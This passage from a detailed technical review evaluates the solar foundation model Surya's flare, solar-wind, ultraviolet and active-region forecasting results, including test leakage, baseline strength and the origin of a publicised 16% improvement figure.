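where p is the chance that a flare is under way at that moment. Take a very active type of sunspot group, with 1.85 strong flares a day, and suppose each lasts half an hour. A flare is then under way about 4% of the time. If the input images contain no clue to the timing, the ideal prediction is only 4% of the way from b to a, which would hardly be visible. A bright flare in the predicted image therefore means that Surya has found a real clue to the timing, or that it brightens regions too readily. Two successes can't distinguish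 between these explanations, because both would produce them.

A larger test would take fairly little computation. The official test period has 17 days in each of nine years, or 153 days. Starting a forecast every 12 minutes would give about 18,000 forecasts, compared with the 20 million examples in Surya's first phase of training. The team would have to decide in advance how bright a patch must be to count as a predicted flare, then compare the results with the GOES list. Researchers could then calculate a TSS for the two-hour forecasts and see whether they beat a simple rule, such as giving a warning whenever a large, complex sunspot group is visible.

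Without such a test, IBM Research went too far in saying that Surya "provided a two-hour lead" over flares. Roy and colleagues more carefully call the results "visual prediction" and distinguish them from conventional flare forecasting, for which they fine-tuned the model. Muñoz-Jaramillo may have been referring to these images with the heading "brittle result" in his 2026 slides, since one of the slides with that heading has the same warning label as his slide on image forecasting.

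### Blurred details

The averaging that should make uncertain flares faint also blurs fine detail. Suppose a bright loop has an even chance of covering a certain pixel in the next image, so the pixel's value will be either 100 or 0. A forecast of 100 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. A forecast of 50 has a squared error of 2,500 in both cases. Training therefore pushes the model towards forecasting 50, a value the pixel will never have, and the loop appears as a grey blur.

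Roy and colleagues show close-ups of 600 by 600 pixels from one-hour forecasts. The predicted arches of gas at 171 Å look softer than in the real image. The predicted magnetic map lacks the finest details, probably because small patches of magnetic field at the surface shift and vanish too quickly to predict.

This loss could make flare forecasts less accurate. The regions most likely to flare have magnetic fields that change sharply over a few thousand kilometres, which is only a few of Surya's pixels. Images predicted more than an hour ahead may lose still more of that contrast, because Surya bases them partly or wholly on its own earlier, blurred predictions. The low average errors at 12 hours don't rule this out, because squared error tends to be lower for a blurred image than for a sharp one with its details slightly out of place.

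The team tried to fix the blurring with a method from AI weather forecasting. They added random noise inside the attention layers, so that Surya would give a different forecast each time it ran. They also replaced the squared error with the continuous ranked probability score, which judges a set of forecasts together:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true value of a pixel, X and X′ are two forecasts of that value made with different noise, and E means the average over many such forecasts. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the true value, and a lower score is better. The second term lowers the score when forecasts differ from each other, so when the outcome is uncertain, a model scores best by producing a range of plausible images. In the example of the loop, half the forecasts should be 100 and half 0. These forecasts score 25, while forecasts that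 are all 50 score 50.

The noisy version produced more detail, especially in the magnetic maps, but it sometimes left blemishes the size of one of the model's patches. The released version of Surya uses the squared error. Roy and colleagues still suggest the noisy approach, or a diffusion model like those that generate pictures, for future versions.

A model that gives a range of forecasts would also let forecasters estimate the probability of a flare. They could run it 100 times from the same images and count how many of the results contain a flare. If 30 did, the forecast would be a 30% chance, and researchers could check such forecasts against what happens. Surya always gives the same image for the same inputs, so it can't produce a probability this way.

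### Cleaner images of faint light

Smoothing is useful where the original images are noisy. In the 94 and 335 Å channels, the cameras collect so few photons that random variation makes the images grainy. Surya can't predict that variation from one hour to the next, so it predicts the underlying brightness. According to Roy and colleagues, the resulting images are more useful than the originals for studying small features.

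They don't measure the improvement, though, and the cleaned image is still a forecast. Surya infers it from observations made at least an hour earlier, so a small loop that appeared in the meantime would be missing, and one that faded might still be there. Scientists who want a cleaner picture of what happened could average several real images. SDO takes ten pictures in each of these channels every two minutes, and averaging them would cut the random noise to about a third. Comparing those averages with Surya's forecasts would also show how many of the faint features in the forecasts are real.

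## Evidence from the day-ahead flare test

The predicted images in the last section came from pretraining alone. For the day-ahead flare test, the team trained Surya further on labelled examples to predict, yes or no, whether a strong flare will start anywhere on the Sun's visible disc in the next 24 hours. The 16% claim refers to this test. Unlike the handful of chosen flare images, the test is scored on misses and false alarms as well as successes.

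### How SuryaBench labels flares

SuryaBench has a flare label for every hour from May 2010 to the end of 2024, based on NOAA's list of flares. Each label depends on the flares that start in the following 24 hours. A flare that starts at 11:55 doesn't count toward the noon label, even if it peaks at 12:10. The team ignored flares below class C because the records of weak flares are incomplete.

In *SuryaBench*, Roy and colleagues turn the remaining flares into a label in two ways. The first looks only at the strongest flare in the 24 hours, and the label is "yes" if that flare is at least M1. The second adds up all the flares:

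L = Σ S × v

Here v is the number after a flare's letter, and S is 1 for class C, 10 for class M and 100 for class X. In their example, the 24 hours contain four flares, of classes C2.2, M3.5, C7.7 and C5.3. The sum is

2.2 + (10 × 3.5) + 7.7 + 5.3 = 50.2

The label is "yes" if the peak fluxes add up to more than 10 millionths of a watt per square metre, the value of a single M1 flare.

Both labels are "yes" in this example, but they can disagree. Without the M3.5 flare, the three C flares would still add up to 15.2, so the second label would stay "yes" while the first would become "no". Surya's published scores use the first label.

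The supplement to *SuryaBench* sets the first label's threshold at 0.0001 watts per square metre, which is class X. This is probably a mistake, since the same passage describes the task as forecasting M and X flares, and the *Surya* paper uses 0.00001.

Hourly labels make the dataset look larger than it is. The 24-hour windows for two labels an hour apart overlap by 23 hours, so one isolated flare produces 24 "yes" labels in a row, all for nearly identical images of the same active region.

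### From 65,536 patches to one answer

Surya's last attention layer produces 1,280 numbers for each of 65,536 patches, or 84 million in all. A flare forecast needs a single number, the probability of a flare, so the fine-tuned model has to combine the patches, a step called pooling. Pooling is a weak point in Surya because each patch mainly describes its own square of the Sun.

Roy and colleagues tried five methods. The simplest are average pooling, which takes the mean of each of the 1,280 numbers over all the patches, and max pooling, which takes the largest value of each. With the rest of the model frozen, both soon gave reasonable flare forecasts and then stopped improving. The researchers explain that max pooling mostly picks out the brightest spots in the image that Surya would have predicted. Brightness is a useful clue because the Sun is brighter when it is active, but it doesn't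 show whether a region's magnetic field is sheared. Averaging also dilutes small features, so a sunspot group that covers 400 patches contributes only 0.6% of the average.

Attention pooling adds another attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each patch. Transformer pooling adds a complete transformer block. On flares, both "overfit heavily", meaning they did well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the number of extra parameters. An ordinary attention layer as wide as Surya's has four tables of 1,280 by 1,280 weights, about 6.6 million in total. Strong flares are rare, and each one appears in up to 24 nearly identical examples, so a layer of that size can easily memorise the regions that flared in the training years.

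The fifth method uses a class token, an extra item that doesn't belong to any patch. The team inserts it after the two spectral layers, and it collects information from the patches in the eight attention layers. The model then calculates its answer from the token's numbers. This adds few parameters because Surya already has the attention layers. Roy and colleagues don't say which pooling method produced their published flare scores, only that their best results came from combining pooling with a second technique, LoRA.

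### Low-rank adaptation

A researcher could leave all of Surya's pretrained weights frozen and train only the pooling step, but the model would then keep describing the Sun in terms suited to drawing the next image. Retraining all 366 million parameters would allow it to change fully, at a high cost in memory and with a greater risk of memorising the few flares. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each of the chosen layers:

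W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

W₀ is a layer's pretrained table of weights, which stays fixed. Fine-tuning adjusts A and B, two much smaller tables. The rank, r, sets their size, and α scales the correction they produce.

Suppose the layer receives 1,280 numbers and produces 1,280 new ones. If r is 8, table A reduces the input to 8 numbers, and table B spreads those 8 back out to 1,280. The model multiplies the result by α/r and adds it to the layer's normal output. The correction can therefore respond to only 8 features of the input, though training chooses which 8. The full table W₀ has 1,638,400 weights, while A and B together have

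(8 × 1,280) + (1,280 × 8) = 20,480,

or 1.25% as many.

SpaceML's guide to fine-tuning Surya uses rank 8 by default. It also sets α to 8, so α/r is 1, and uses 10% dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the correction's input during training to discourage memorising. The published flare scores may have used other settings. Roy and colleagues also describe a penalty on large values in A and B, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original.

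By default, the corrections apply to Surya's attention and feed-forward layers. The large tables of frequency weights in the spectral layers keep their pretrained values.

### The scores and the counts behind them

Roy and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with two general image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50.

| Score | Surya | AlexNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSS | 0.436 | 0.358 | 0.018 |
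| HSS | 0.522 | 0.398 | 0.028 |
| F1 | 0.561 | 0.454 | 0.055 |

Surya is ahead on all three measures, but the scores are hard to picture. The paper doesn't give the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. Those can be worked out, because the three scores depend on only three quantities: the share of cases with a flare (p), the share of flares caught (h) and the share of quiet cases that drew a false alarm (f). If a is the share of all cases with an alarm, so that a = ph + (1 − p)f, then

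TSS = h − f

HSS = 2p(1 − p)(h − f) / [p + a(1 − 2p)]

F1 = 2ph / (p + a)

Surya's three scores imply a flare share between 10% and 11%, as do AlexNet's. This agreement is a good sign that the method works and that both models were scored on the same test. ResNet50's scores are too close to zero to determine the share on their own, but they are consistent with the same value after allowing for rounding.

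The table shows the result for 1,000 cases, about 105 of which have a flare. These counts are reconstructed from the rounded scores, not published, and could be off by one or two.

| Per 1,000 cases | Flares caught | Flares missed | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 48 | 57 | 18 | 92.5% |
| AlexNet | 42 | 63 | 39 | 89.8% |
| ResNet50 | 3 | 102 | 12 | 88.6% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 105 | 0 | 89.5% |

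Surya caught 48 of the 105 flares and missed 57. Its alarms were fairly reliable, with 48 of 66 correct (73%), compared with 52% for AlexNet. The two models differed most in false alarms. Surya raised fewer than half as many as AlexNet, but caught only 6 more flares.

Surya's forecasts of no flare are much less useful than its forecasts of a flare. A flare followed 57 of the 934 no-flare forecasts, or 6.1%, compared with 6.9% for AlexNet's no-flare forecasts and an average rate of 10.5%. Switching from AlexNet to Surya would greatly help an airline that wants to avoid pointless rerouting but do little for an astronaut who needs a safe day for a spacewalk.

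Surya gave only 66 alarms, though there were 105 flares. This suggests that the team used a fairly high probability threshold for alarms, perhaps 50%, though the paper doesn't give one. With a lower threshold, Surya would catch more flares and give more false alarms, and its TSS would probably rise. The same is true of AlexNet, which gave 81 alarms, so the gap between the two models could grow or shrink. In the forecasts by Bloomfield and colleagues from 1996 to 2010, raising the threshold from 10% to 40% changed the TSS by 0.20, more than twice Surya's lead of 0.078 over AlexNet. A fairer comparison would use the best threshold for each model, or compare the probabilities directly.

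### How strong the competition was

AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet50, from 2016, were designed to recognise everyday objects in photographs. Roy and colleagues chose them because earlier flare studies by Pandey, a member of the Surya team, had used such networks on images of the whole Sun. That earlier use makes them reasonable starting points but doesn't show that they were the best existing flare forecasters, so SpaceML's guide goes too far when it describes Surya's gain as an improvement over the "prior state-of-the-art".

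ResNet50's result is so poor that something probably went wrong in its training. With a TSS of 0.018, it almost never predicted a flare, and it was right less often than a forecaster who always says "no". The *SuryaBench* paper, by many of the same people, tested five networks on the same kind of task:

| Model in *SuryaBench* | TSS | HSS |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| MobileNet | 0.326 | 0.312 |
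| ResNet18 | 0.320 | 0.317 |
| ResNet34 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| ResNet50 | 0.261 | 0.281 |

ResNet50 came last here too, but it had real skill. The larger ResNets did worse than the smaller ones, and Roy and colleagues suggest that they overfitted because they were too big for the amount of data. Surya's lead over ResNet50 in its own paper is therefore very weak evidence of its forecasting ability, and the comparison with AlexNet matters more.

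AlexNet's TSS is almost the same in *SuryaBench* and *Surya*, but its HSS shows that the two papers report different experiments. A model's HSS equals its TSS when it gives as many alarms as there are flares, and is higher when it gives fewer. AlexNet gave slightly too many alarms in *SuryaBench* and clearly too few in *Surya*, so the team must have changed the threshold, the training or the test days.

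The F1 scores in the two papers aren't comparable. *SuryaBench* gives AlexNet a "macro" F1 of 0.679, which is the average of one F1 score for flares and another for quiet cases. Quiet cases are easy to predict, so they raise the average. Surya's 0.561 is not a macro F1. On the reconstructed counts, its macro F1 would be about 0.76.

The test lacks two simpler comparisons. The first is a rule that forecasts a flare for tomorrow whenever there was one in the past 24 hours. It needs no images or AI, and it could be hard to beat because active regions that have just flared often flare again. The second is Surya's own architecture, trained on the flare labels without pretraining. Surya differs from AlexNet in design and size as well as pretraining, and perhaps also in input images, since the papers don't specify what the older networks received. The test therefore can't show that pretraining is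 what helped, which is the main thing to establish about a foundation model.

Roy and colleagues stress that Surya outperformed the other models with fewer trainable parameters, meaning those adjusted in fine-tuning. This helps researchers with little hardware, but Surya still needs all 366 million parameters to make a forecast, and they came from a long pretraining run on 128 chips.

Surya's TSS of 0.436 is also below every earlier day-ahead score in Shao and colleagues' review, the lowest of which is 0.46. Those scores come from other data, and some may have been calculated at whichever threshold gave the highest TSS, but Surya's score is no evidence that it beats the best specialised models.

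### Where the 16% came from

The published table doesn't contain a 16% improvement. Surya's gains over AlexNet are

- TSS: 0.436 / 0.358 = 1.22, or 22%;
- HSS: 0.522 / 0.398 = 1.31, or 31%;
- F1: 0.561 / 0.454 = 1.24, or 24%.

Other ways of calculating the improvement don't give 16% either. The absolute gains are 0.078, 0.124 and 0.107. On the reconstructed counts, Surya caught about 14% more flares than AlexNet and made 26% fewer errors. If "accuracy" means the share of correct answers, as it usually does, the improvement was only about 3%, from 89.8% to 92.5%.

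The project's other pages give different figures for the gain in TSS. The code page for terrastackai's *terratorch-surya*, a version of the software adapted for TerraTorch, lists 22%, as does SpaceML's guide. A copy of the model's page on Hugging Face, NASA and IBM's *Surya 1.0*, gives 15% for the 24-hour test for M and X flares. NASA's press release also gave 15% before the correction to 16%. None of these pages explains how 15% or 16% was calculated, and the *Surya* paper includes neither figure.

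A TSS of 0.436 is a 16% improvement over a score of 0.376, but no model in either paper has that score. A 16% improvement over AlexNet's 0.358 would have given Surya a score of 0.415. Most likely, the press figures came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and the team improved the model or changed the test before finishing the paper. NASA's correction on the day of release fits this explanation because it suggests that the number was still changing, but no source confirms the explanation.

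The 22% figure is better to quote because anyone can check it against published scores. So if anything, the publicity understated the gain in TSS.

### Which days were in the test

Roy and colleagues don't give the dates of the flare test, which determine whether Surya had seen the test images in pretraining. The project's papers and data pages describe four possible sets of test days. Two of the data pages are for the flare labels: *Solar Flare Forecasting Labels*, from around the time of Surya's release, and the later *Full-disk Solar Flare Forecasting Dataset*.

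| Source | Test days | Seen in pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| *Surya* paper | 15–31 January, 2011–2019 | No |
| *SuryaBench* paper | All of 2020 | No |
| *Solar Flare Forecasting Labels* | October–December, 2010–2024 | Yes, for 2011–2019 |
| *Full-disk Solar Flare Forecasting Dataset* | All of 2020–2024 | No |

The flare rate rules out 2020. If 10.5% of that year's hourly labels were "yes", there would have been about 920 of them. An isolated flare produces 24 "yes" labels, so the year would have needed at least 38 strong flares, but the Sun had no spots on more than half the days of 2020. The rate is probably too low for the years 2020 to 2024 together, since they include the very active maximum of the current cycle.

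The test images most likely come from the January days, the only test set that the *Surya* paper defines. Those days include both active and quiet years, so a flare rate of about 10% is plausible. If the test used them, its images were not in the pretraining data, and the remaining risk of leakage comes mainly from long-lived active regions that the Sun's rotation brought back into view.

There is a real possibility, though, that the test data came from October to December, which would be a serious problem. Surya would have seen the images for 9 of the 15 years during pretraining, when it learned to predict how the same active regions would look an hour later, including any flares. AlexNet and ResNet50 would not have had this pretraining. There would also be some leakage in the fine-tuning, because its training data covers January to June, and an active region that crossed the disc at New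 Year would appear in both the training and test data.

The data split on the later label page fixes these problems. It uses 15 February to 31 December of the years up to 2019 for training, 15 to 31 January for checking progress, and 2020 to 2024 for the final test. The first halves of January and February go in a separate file named "leaky validation". A researcher could measure how much leakage raises a model's score by comparing its score on that file with its score on the clean January days. Both January flares in Surya's best predicted images fall in the period that this page calls leaky.

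A test on the January days would be clean but small. Seventeen days in each of nine years gives 3,672 hourly cases, of which about 390 would be followed by a flare. An isolated flare accounts for 24 cases, so those 390 represent only about 16 separate active spells. Surya's 6 extra hits per 1,000 cases would come to about 22 cases, slightly fewer than one isolated flare produces. It would also have about 77 fewer false alarms, equivalent to a little over three days of hourly cases. One or two active regions could account for much of Surya's lead. The paper gives a single score per model, without error margins or repeated runs, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

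The later page calls the January days "validation", which suggests another possible bias. Researchers normally use validation data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If the team did this and reported scores on the same days, all the scores would be somewhat too high. The effect could be larger for Surya, because the team tried several pooling methods for it.

### Later results from the project's own members

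Roy and colleagues describe their flare models as "proof-of-concept studies" that they had not optimised for operational forecasting. The flare specialists at Georgia State University have since released fine-tuned versions. Their page, *Surya Flare Forecasting Models*, offers separate models for flares of at least class C, M or X, along with the older networks for comparison. Each model uses current images and images from an hour earlier. The page lists no scores, so readers have to run the models to find out how well they work. Repeating the full experiment takes about 70 terabytes of images, which is more than many research groups can handle.

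Kshitiz Mandal, who helped train Surya, wrote a 2026 master's thesis on the model at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The abstract reports "strong performance" after fine-tuning with LoRA but gives no figures for flares.

A score for 2020 to 2024 would be the most useful next result. Those years were not in Surya's pretraining data, and they contain many more strong flares than half of January in nine different years. The labels and fine-tuned models for this test are already public.

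## Evidence from other solar forecasting tasks

Pretraining a foundation model is worthwhile only if what it learns helps with many tasks. SuryaBench has six tasks, and Roy and colleagues report results for Surya on four: flare forecasting, outlining active regions, forecasting the solar wind and estimating the Sun's ultraviolet output. On all four, Surya fine-tuned with LoRA beat the networks they trained for comparison. But as with flares, they didn't test a copy of Surya without pretraining on the other tasks, so the scores don't show how much pretraining helped.

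### Outlining active regions

In this task, the model marks every pixel that belongs to an active region with a polarity inversion line, where strong flares tend to start. Nobody drew the correct outlines by hand. In *SuryaBench*, Roy and colleagues explain that a program makes them from HMI's line-of-sight magnetic map, in four steps:

- mark the pixels above +50 gauss on one map and those below −50 gauss on another;
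- delete patches smaller than 100 pixels;
- thicken the remaining patches with a filter 10 pixels wide;
- find where the positive and negative patches now overlap, and keep only the active regions with such an overlap.

Applied to hourly maps from 2011 to 2024, the program produced 119,454 outlines. The main score is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the model's outline with the program's:

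IoU = (pixels marked in both) / (pixels marked in at least one)

Surya's IoU was 0.768, compared with 0.688 for a U-Net, a standard network for outlining objects in images. On the Dice coefficient, a similar measure that gives more weight to the shared area, Surya scored 0.853 and the U-Net 0.801.

Surya is clearly ahead, but the task requires almost no knowledge of the Sun. The labels come from a magnetic map that is one of Surya's 13 input channels, so anyone could get a perfect score by repeating the four steps that produced them. The test mainly measures how much fine detail Surya keeps when it compresses each patch to 1,280 numbers.

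The labels come from a threshold-based method, the kind Roy and colleagues call "brittle" and sensitive to noise when they justify using a neural network. A network that copies the labels well will copy their mistakes too. Comparing Surya's outlines with ones drawn by solar physicists would show whether it improves on the threshold-based method.

The U-Net's low score is also a little suspicious. A U-Net slides small filters across an image, which should suit a rule that mostly concerns neighbouring pixels. The paper doesn't describe how the team trained the network, so it may have been a weak baseline.

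### Solar wind four days ahead

The solar wind reaches the Earth at speeds from about 240 to 880 kilometres per second. Most of the fast wind comes from coronal holes, dark patches of the corona where magnetic field lines extend into space instead of looping back. In this task, Surya uses images of the Sun to predict the wind speed near the Earth four days later. The team scored its predictions against hourly measurements from the ACE spacecraft, which sits between the Earth and the Sun. The dataset contains 120,748 hourly measurements from 2010 to 2023.

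The fixed four-day gap makes the task harder. Wind at about 430 kilometres per second takes four days to arrive, but wind at 700 takes only two and a half, so it leaves the Sun a day and a half after the image was taken. By then the Sun has turned about 20 degrees. To predict a fast stream, the model has to pick out a coronal hole that doesn't face the Earth yet.

Roy and colleagues compare Surya with the two image networks from the flare test and with published results for other methods. They report error as root mean squared error.

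| Method | Main input | Error (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 118.6 |
| ESWF | Coronal holes | 108.2 |
| WSA | Surface magnetic maps | 99.5 |
| ResNet50 | Images | 93.8 |
| Repeating the last rotation | Wind speed 27 days earlier | 89 |
| WindNet (two versions) | Images | 84.3 and 85.9 |
| **Surya** | Images | 75.9 |
| Two models from 2025 | Solar images or coronal holes, plus earlier wind speed | 61 to 71 |
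| Physics simulations | Settings tuned to each rotation | 47 to 85 |

Both AlexNet and ResNet50 did worse than repeating the wind speed from 27 days earlier, which needs no images at all. Beating them therefore means little. The better evidence is that Surya's error was 15% lower than that of the repeated forecast and 10% lower than that of the better version of WindNet, an earlier network built for this task. (Vishal Upendran, who led the work on WindNet, is also on Surya's science team.)

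Roy and colleagues call the comparison with the 2025 models unfair because those models also use recent wind measurements. That is reasonable if the question is how much Surya can learn from images, but a forecaster already has the wind measurements and would choose the more accurate model. The obvious next step is to give a fine-tuned Surya the same measurements and see whether it outperforms the 2025 models. The simulations' developers adjusted the settings separately for each rotation in the test, which Roy and colleagues liken to fitting a model to its own test data.

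They also warn against reading too much into the table, since the studies tested their methods on different dates. The solar wind is easier to predict in some years than in others, so a gap of 10% could easily come from the choice of dates.

Leakage is a bigger worry here than in the flare test. Coronal holes often last for several rotations, which is why repeating the last rotation works as well as it does. If the team used the same January test days as in pretraining, the training images from one rotation earlier or later would often show the same coronal hole, with a similar wind speed. The paper doesn't list the test days for this task. A test on the years after 2019, with no fine-tuning on those years, would remove this worry.

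Surya reached its score after 10,000 training steps, compared with 18,000 for AlexNet and 20,000 for ResNet50. Pretraining is meant to speed up later learning, but these counts exclude Surya's 192,000 pretraining steps, and each Surya step takes far more computation than an AlexNet step.

### Ultraviolet output in 1,343 bands

In the ultraviolet task, the model uses images of the Sun to estimate how much extreme ultraviolet light the Sun is giving off at that moment in each of 1,343 narrow wavelength bands, so the task involves no forecasting. This light affects radio signals and changes the drag on satellites. The correct values come from SDO's EVE instrument, part of which has failed. A model that could estimate the failed part's readings from images could supply the missing measurements.

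Roy and colleagues compare Surya with the two image networks and with the Flare Irradiance Spectral Model (FISM), which is in operational use.

| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 0.000126 | 0.0045 | 1.48% |
| AlexNet | 0.000131 | 0.0062 | 1.68% |
| ResNet50 | 0.003041 | 0.0530 | 8.86% |
| FISM | 0.00031 | – | 1.5% |

Surya's percentage error of 1.48% matches FISM's 1.5% after rounding, but FISM's mean squared error is about two and a half times Surya's. AlexNet, which had no pretraining on solar data, beats FISM by almost as much in squared error, so Surya's advantage over FISM seems to come mostly from using images. Compared with AlexNet, Surya's squared error is 4% lower, its percentage error 12% lower and its absolute error 27% lower, so pretraining may have reduced typical errors more than large ones.

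FISM draws on three instruments and three other indicators of solar activity, including the Sun's radio brightness, while Surya needs only SDO's images. That would help if one of the other instruments failed. But Surya still depends on one of those instruments, EVE, because it was trained for this task on EVE's spectra and the correction for AIA's fading cameras also relies on EVE.

Roy and colleagues take the low squared error as a sign that Surya handles extreme events such as large flares better than FISM. This is hard to judge because the test data lack some of the most extreme cases. Roy and colleagues say in *SuryaBench* that they removed times when AIA's images were saturated, which they note is common during large flares.

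The *Surya* paper also reports inconsistent absolute errors. Its discussion gives 0.0043 for Surya, 0.0065 for AlexNet and 0.0256 for ResNet50. The three models rank in the same order as in the table, but ResNet50's error is less than half the table's value. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of figures come from different training runs.

Another problem is that Surya's 1.48% error may not be the error in the Sun's actual output. The square root of the model's mean squared error is 0.011, as large as the highest value in the EVE dataset. A model with errors that big couldn't be accurate to within 1.5%, so the team must have calculated the squared error on rescaled numbers, and they may have done the same for the percentage error. If, for example, they took logarithms and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.0045 on that scale would be an error of about 7.6%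 in the light itself. The ranking of the models would still hold if the team scored FISM in the same way.

The baselines in *SuryaBench* can't resolve this because its tables list identical scores for three ResNets on the ultraviolet and solar wind tasks, which is almost certainly a copying error. One of those networks is also listed with a mean absolute error above its root mean squared error, which is mathematically impossible.

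### Forecasting new active regions

Flare forecasts predict whether a visible active region will release its energy. Forecasting a new region requires detecting magnetic field that is still rising through the Sun's interior, where cameras can't see it. The best clues come from sound waves, which move gas at the surface up and down every few minutes as they pass through the Sun. Rising magnetic field changes the strength and travel time of these waves. A forecast of a new region could also help with flare forecasting, because flare models can't assess a region that doesn't exist yet. But it wouldn't show whether the new region will flare.

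The introduction to the *Surya* paper lists this task among those the team demonstrated, yet the paper gives no result for it. A figure in *SuryaBench* shows forecasts for two regions by "HelioFM", probably an early name for Surya, again without a score. The fine-tuning code released with the model leaves the task out. (Surya also has no published result on SuryaBench's sixth task, calculating the magnetic field in the corona.)

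Surya's inputs probably cause much of the difficulty. The useful sound waves have frequencies of 2 to 6 millihertz, so each cycle takes about 3 to 8 minutes. HMI can follow them because it measures the surface velocity every 45 seconds. Surya receives only two velocity maps an hour apart, each combining 12 minutes of measurements, so most of the signal is lost before the data reach the model.

SuryaBench's emergence dataset avoids this problem by directly providing measurements of the sound waves' strength over time for 50 regions. The best baseline was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a fairly small network for sequential data. Its error was 0.118, compared with about 0.39 for two larger networks. Fifty regions are very few for training a large model. Pretraining should help with this kind of shortage, but Surya was pretrained on images, not sound waves.

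### The specialised models of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, NASA (2026) announced that a team with COFFIES, a NASA-funded centre that studies the Sun's interior, could predict new active regions up to 12 hours before they appear. On the same day, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's *New AI Model Detects Hidden Signs of Solar Eruptions* described EarlyDetect, a model that predicts them nearly nine hours ahead on average.

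These are almost certainly two announcements of one model. EarlyDetect forecasts the next 12 hours, which matches NASA's figure, and its developers include researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center. The same group developed earlier models, and NJIT's *SolARED*, the website for the group's dataset, lists papers on them going back to 2023. Spiridon Kasapis of Princeton, who worked on active regions for Surya, co-wrote several of these papers and the EarlyDetect preprint.

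That preprint, *Forecasting Continuum Intensity for Solar Active Region Emergence Prediction using Transformers* (Tirona, Patil and colleagues, January 2026), divides the area around each region into a grid of 81 tiles. A small transformer uses 110 hours of measurements of sound waves and magnetic field to predict each tile's visible brightness over the next 12 hours. Sunspots are dark, so a sustained drop in brightness marks the arrival of a new region.

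A model trained only to minimise squared error tended to predict the drop too late. Tirona and colleagues therefore added a penalty for late forecasts:

penalty = average of max(0, ŷ − y)

Here y is the real brightness and ŷ the predicted brightness. The extra penalty applies when the model predicts a bright surface after it has gone dark, but not when it predicts darkness too soon. This pushes the model towards earlier forecasts, though it also penalizes false alarms less than late forecasts.

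The team had 46 usable regions and tested the model on five of them. The table shows how far apart in time the predicted and real drops were, averaged over the tiles where both occurred. A perfect forecast would score zero and could still give up to 12 hours' notice.

| Active region | Earlier LSTM | EarlyDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 11698 | 23.0 hours late | 9.8 hours early |
| 11726 | 8.6 hours early | 9.4 hours early |
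| 13165 | 20.8 hours early | 26.3 hours early |
| 13179 | 0.7 hours late | 17.0 hours late |
| 13183 | 7.5 hours late | 4.8 hours late |
| Average | 0.4 hours late | 4.7 hours early |

EarlyDetect's average depends heavily on one region, 13165. Without that region, the average would be more than half an hour late. The five results vary so much that the average has a standard error of about 7 hours, so the true figure could well be zero. The figure of nearly nine hours in NJIT's announcement is about twice this average but close to the preprint's median of 9.4 hours.

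The results for single tiles are even weaker. Of the 20 tiles in which EarlyDetect predicted a real drop, it was early in 7, on time in 1 and late in 12. The LSTM's counts were the same. EarlyDetect has a better average because some of its forecasts were 41, 67 and 70 hours early. Tirona and colleagues count these as advance warnings, but the model forecasts only 12 hours ahead, so a drop predicted 70 hours early is a wrong forecast for a place where a region later happened to emerge.

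EarlyDetect also gave false alarms in 3 of the 14 tiles that stayed quiet, compared with 1 for the LSTM, and each model missed one emerging tile. Tirona and colleagues accept the extra false alarms in exchange for earlier detection, but there could be many more across the whole Sun. Every area in the test produced a new region, and the researchers chose the row of tiles where it emerged, which a forecaster couldn't know in advance. Nearly 900 tiles of this size would fit within 60 degrees of the centre of the disc, so even if only 1% of them gave a false alarm, there would be about nine at a time.

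How researchers score these forecasts can change the result. *Solar Active Regions Emergence Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2024) reported that an earlier LSTM predicted the emergence of three regions 5, 10 and 29 hours ahead in an operational setting. All three are also in the EarlyDetect test. When Tirona and colleagues applied one fixed definition of emergence to every region, the LSTM's average lead time disappeared. They suggest that earlier studies may have benefited from adjusting the threshold for each event.

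In daily use, processing the velocity data would take about 4 of the 12 hours, leaving at most 8 hours of notice. That could still be useful, but the model first needs to be tested on many more regions and on long periods of quiet Sun. The group's data are growing slowly. *Prediction of Magnetic Flux Evolution During Solar Active Region Emergence* (Dogan, Kasapis and colleagues, 2026) used 53 regions to forecast the magnetic field itself as a region emerges.

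## Evidence from outside tests and competing models

Nearly all of Surya's flare scores so far come from the team that built it. Bauer and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen ran the main outside test with partners in Spain and the US. In October 2026 they published their own flare model, ARENA, and compared it with a copy of Surya that they had fine-tuned.

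### Surya in a new solar cycle

The models made the same day-ahead forecasts for the whole disc as in the developers' test. Bauer and colleagues scored them on images from January 2020 to April 2023, the early years of Solar Cycle 25, because none of these were in Surya's pretraining data. They fine-tuned Surya on images from 2010 to either 2016, according to their description, or 2017, according to their results table.

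They compared Surya with three other models:

- P-CNN, which Francisco and colleagues published in 2025, cuts each image of the Sun into rectangular tiles, scores each tile for flares, and uses the highest score as the forecast for the whole Sun.
- The full-disc model is a ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network. Bauer and colleagues trained it from scratch on images of the whole Sun, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels.
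- ARENA uses the same small network on close-ups of active regions.

| Score | Surya | P-CNN | Full-disc model | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSS | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HSS | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Flaring cases caught | 57% | 82% | 81% | 87% |
| Alarms that were correct | 54% | 39% | 34% | 31% |

Surya has the highest HSS and F1 but the lowest TSS because it gives far fewer alarms than the other models. Based on the scores, a strong flare followed about 160 of every 1,000 test images. Surya would catch about 90 of those 160 and give 80 false alarms. P-CNN would catch 130 and give 200 false alarms, and ARENA would catch 140 and give 300.

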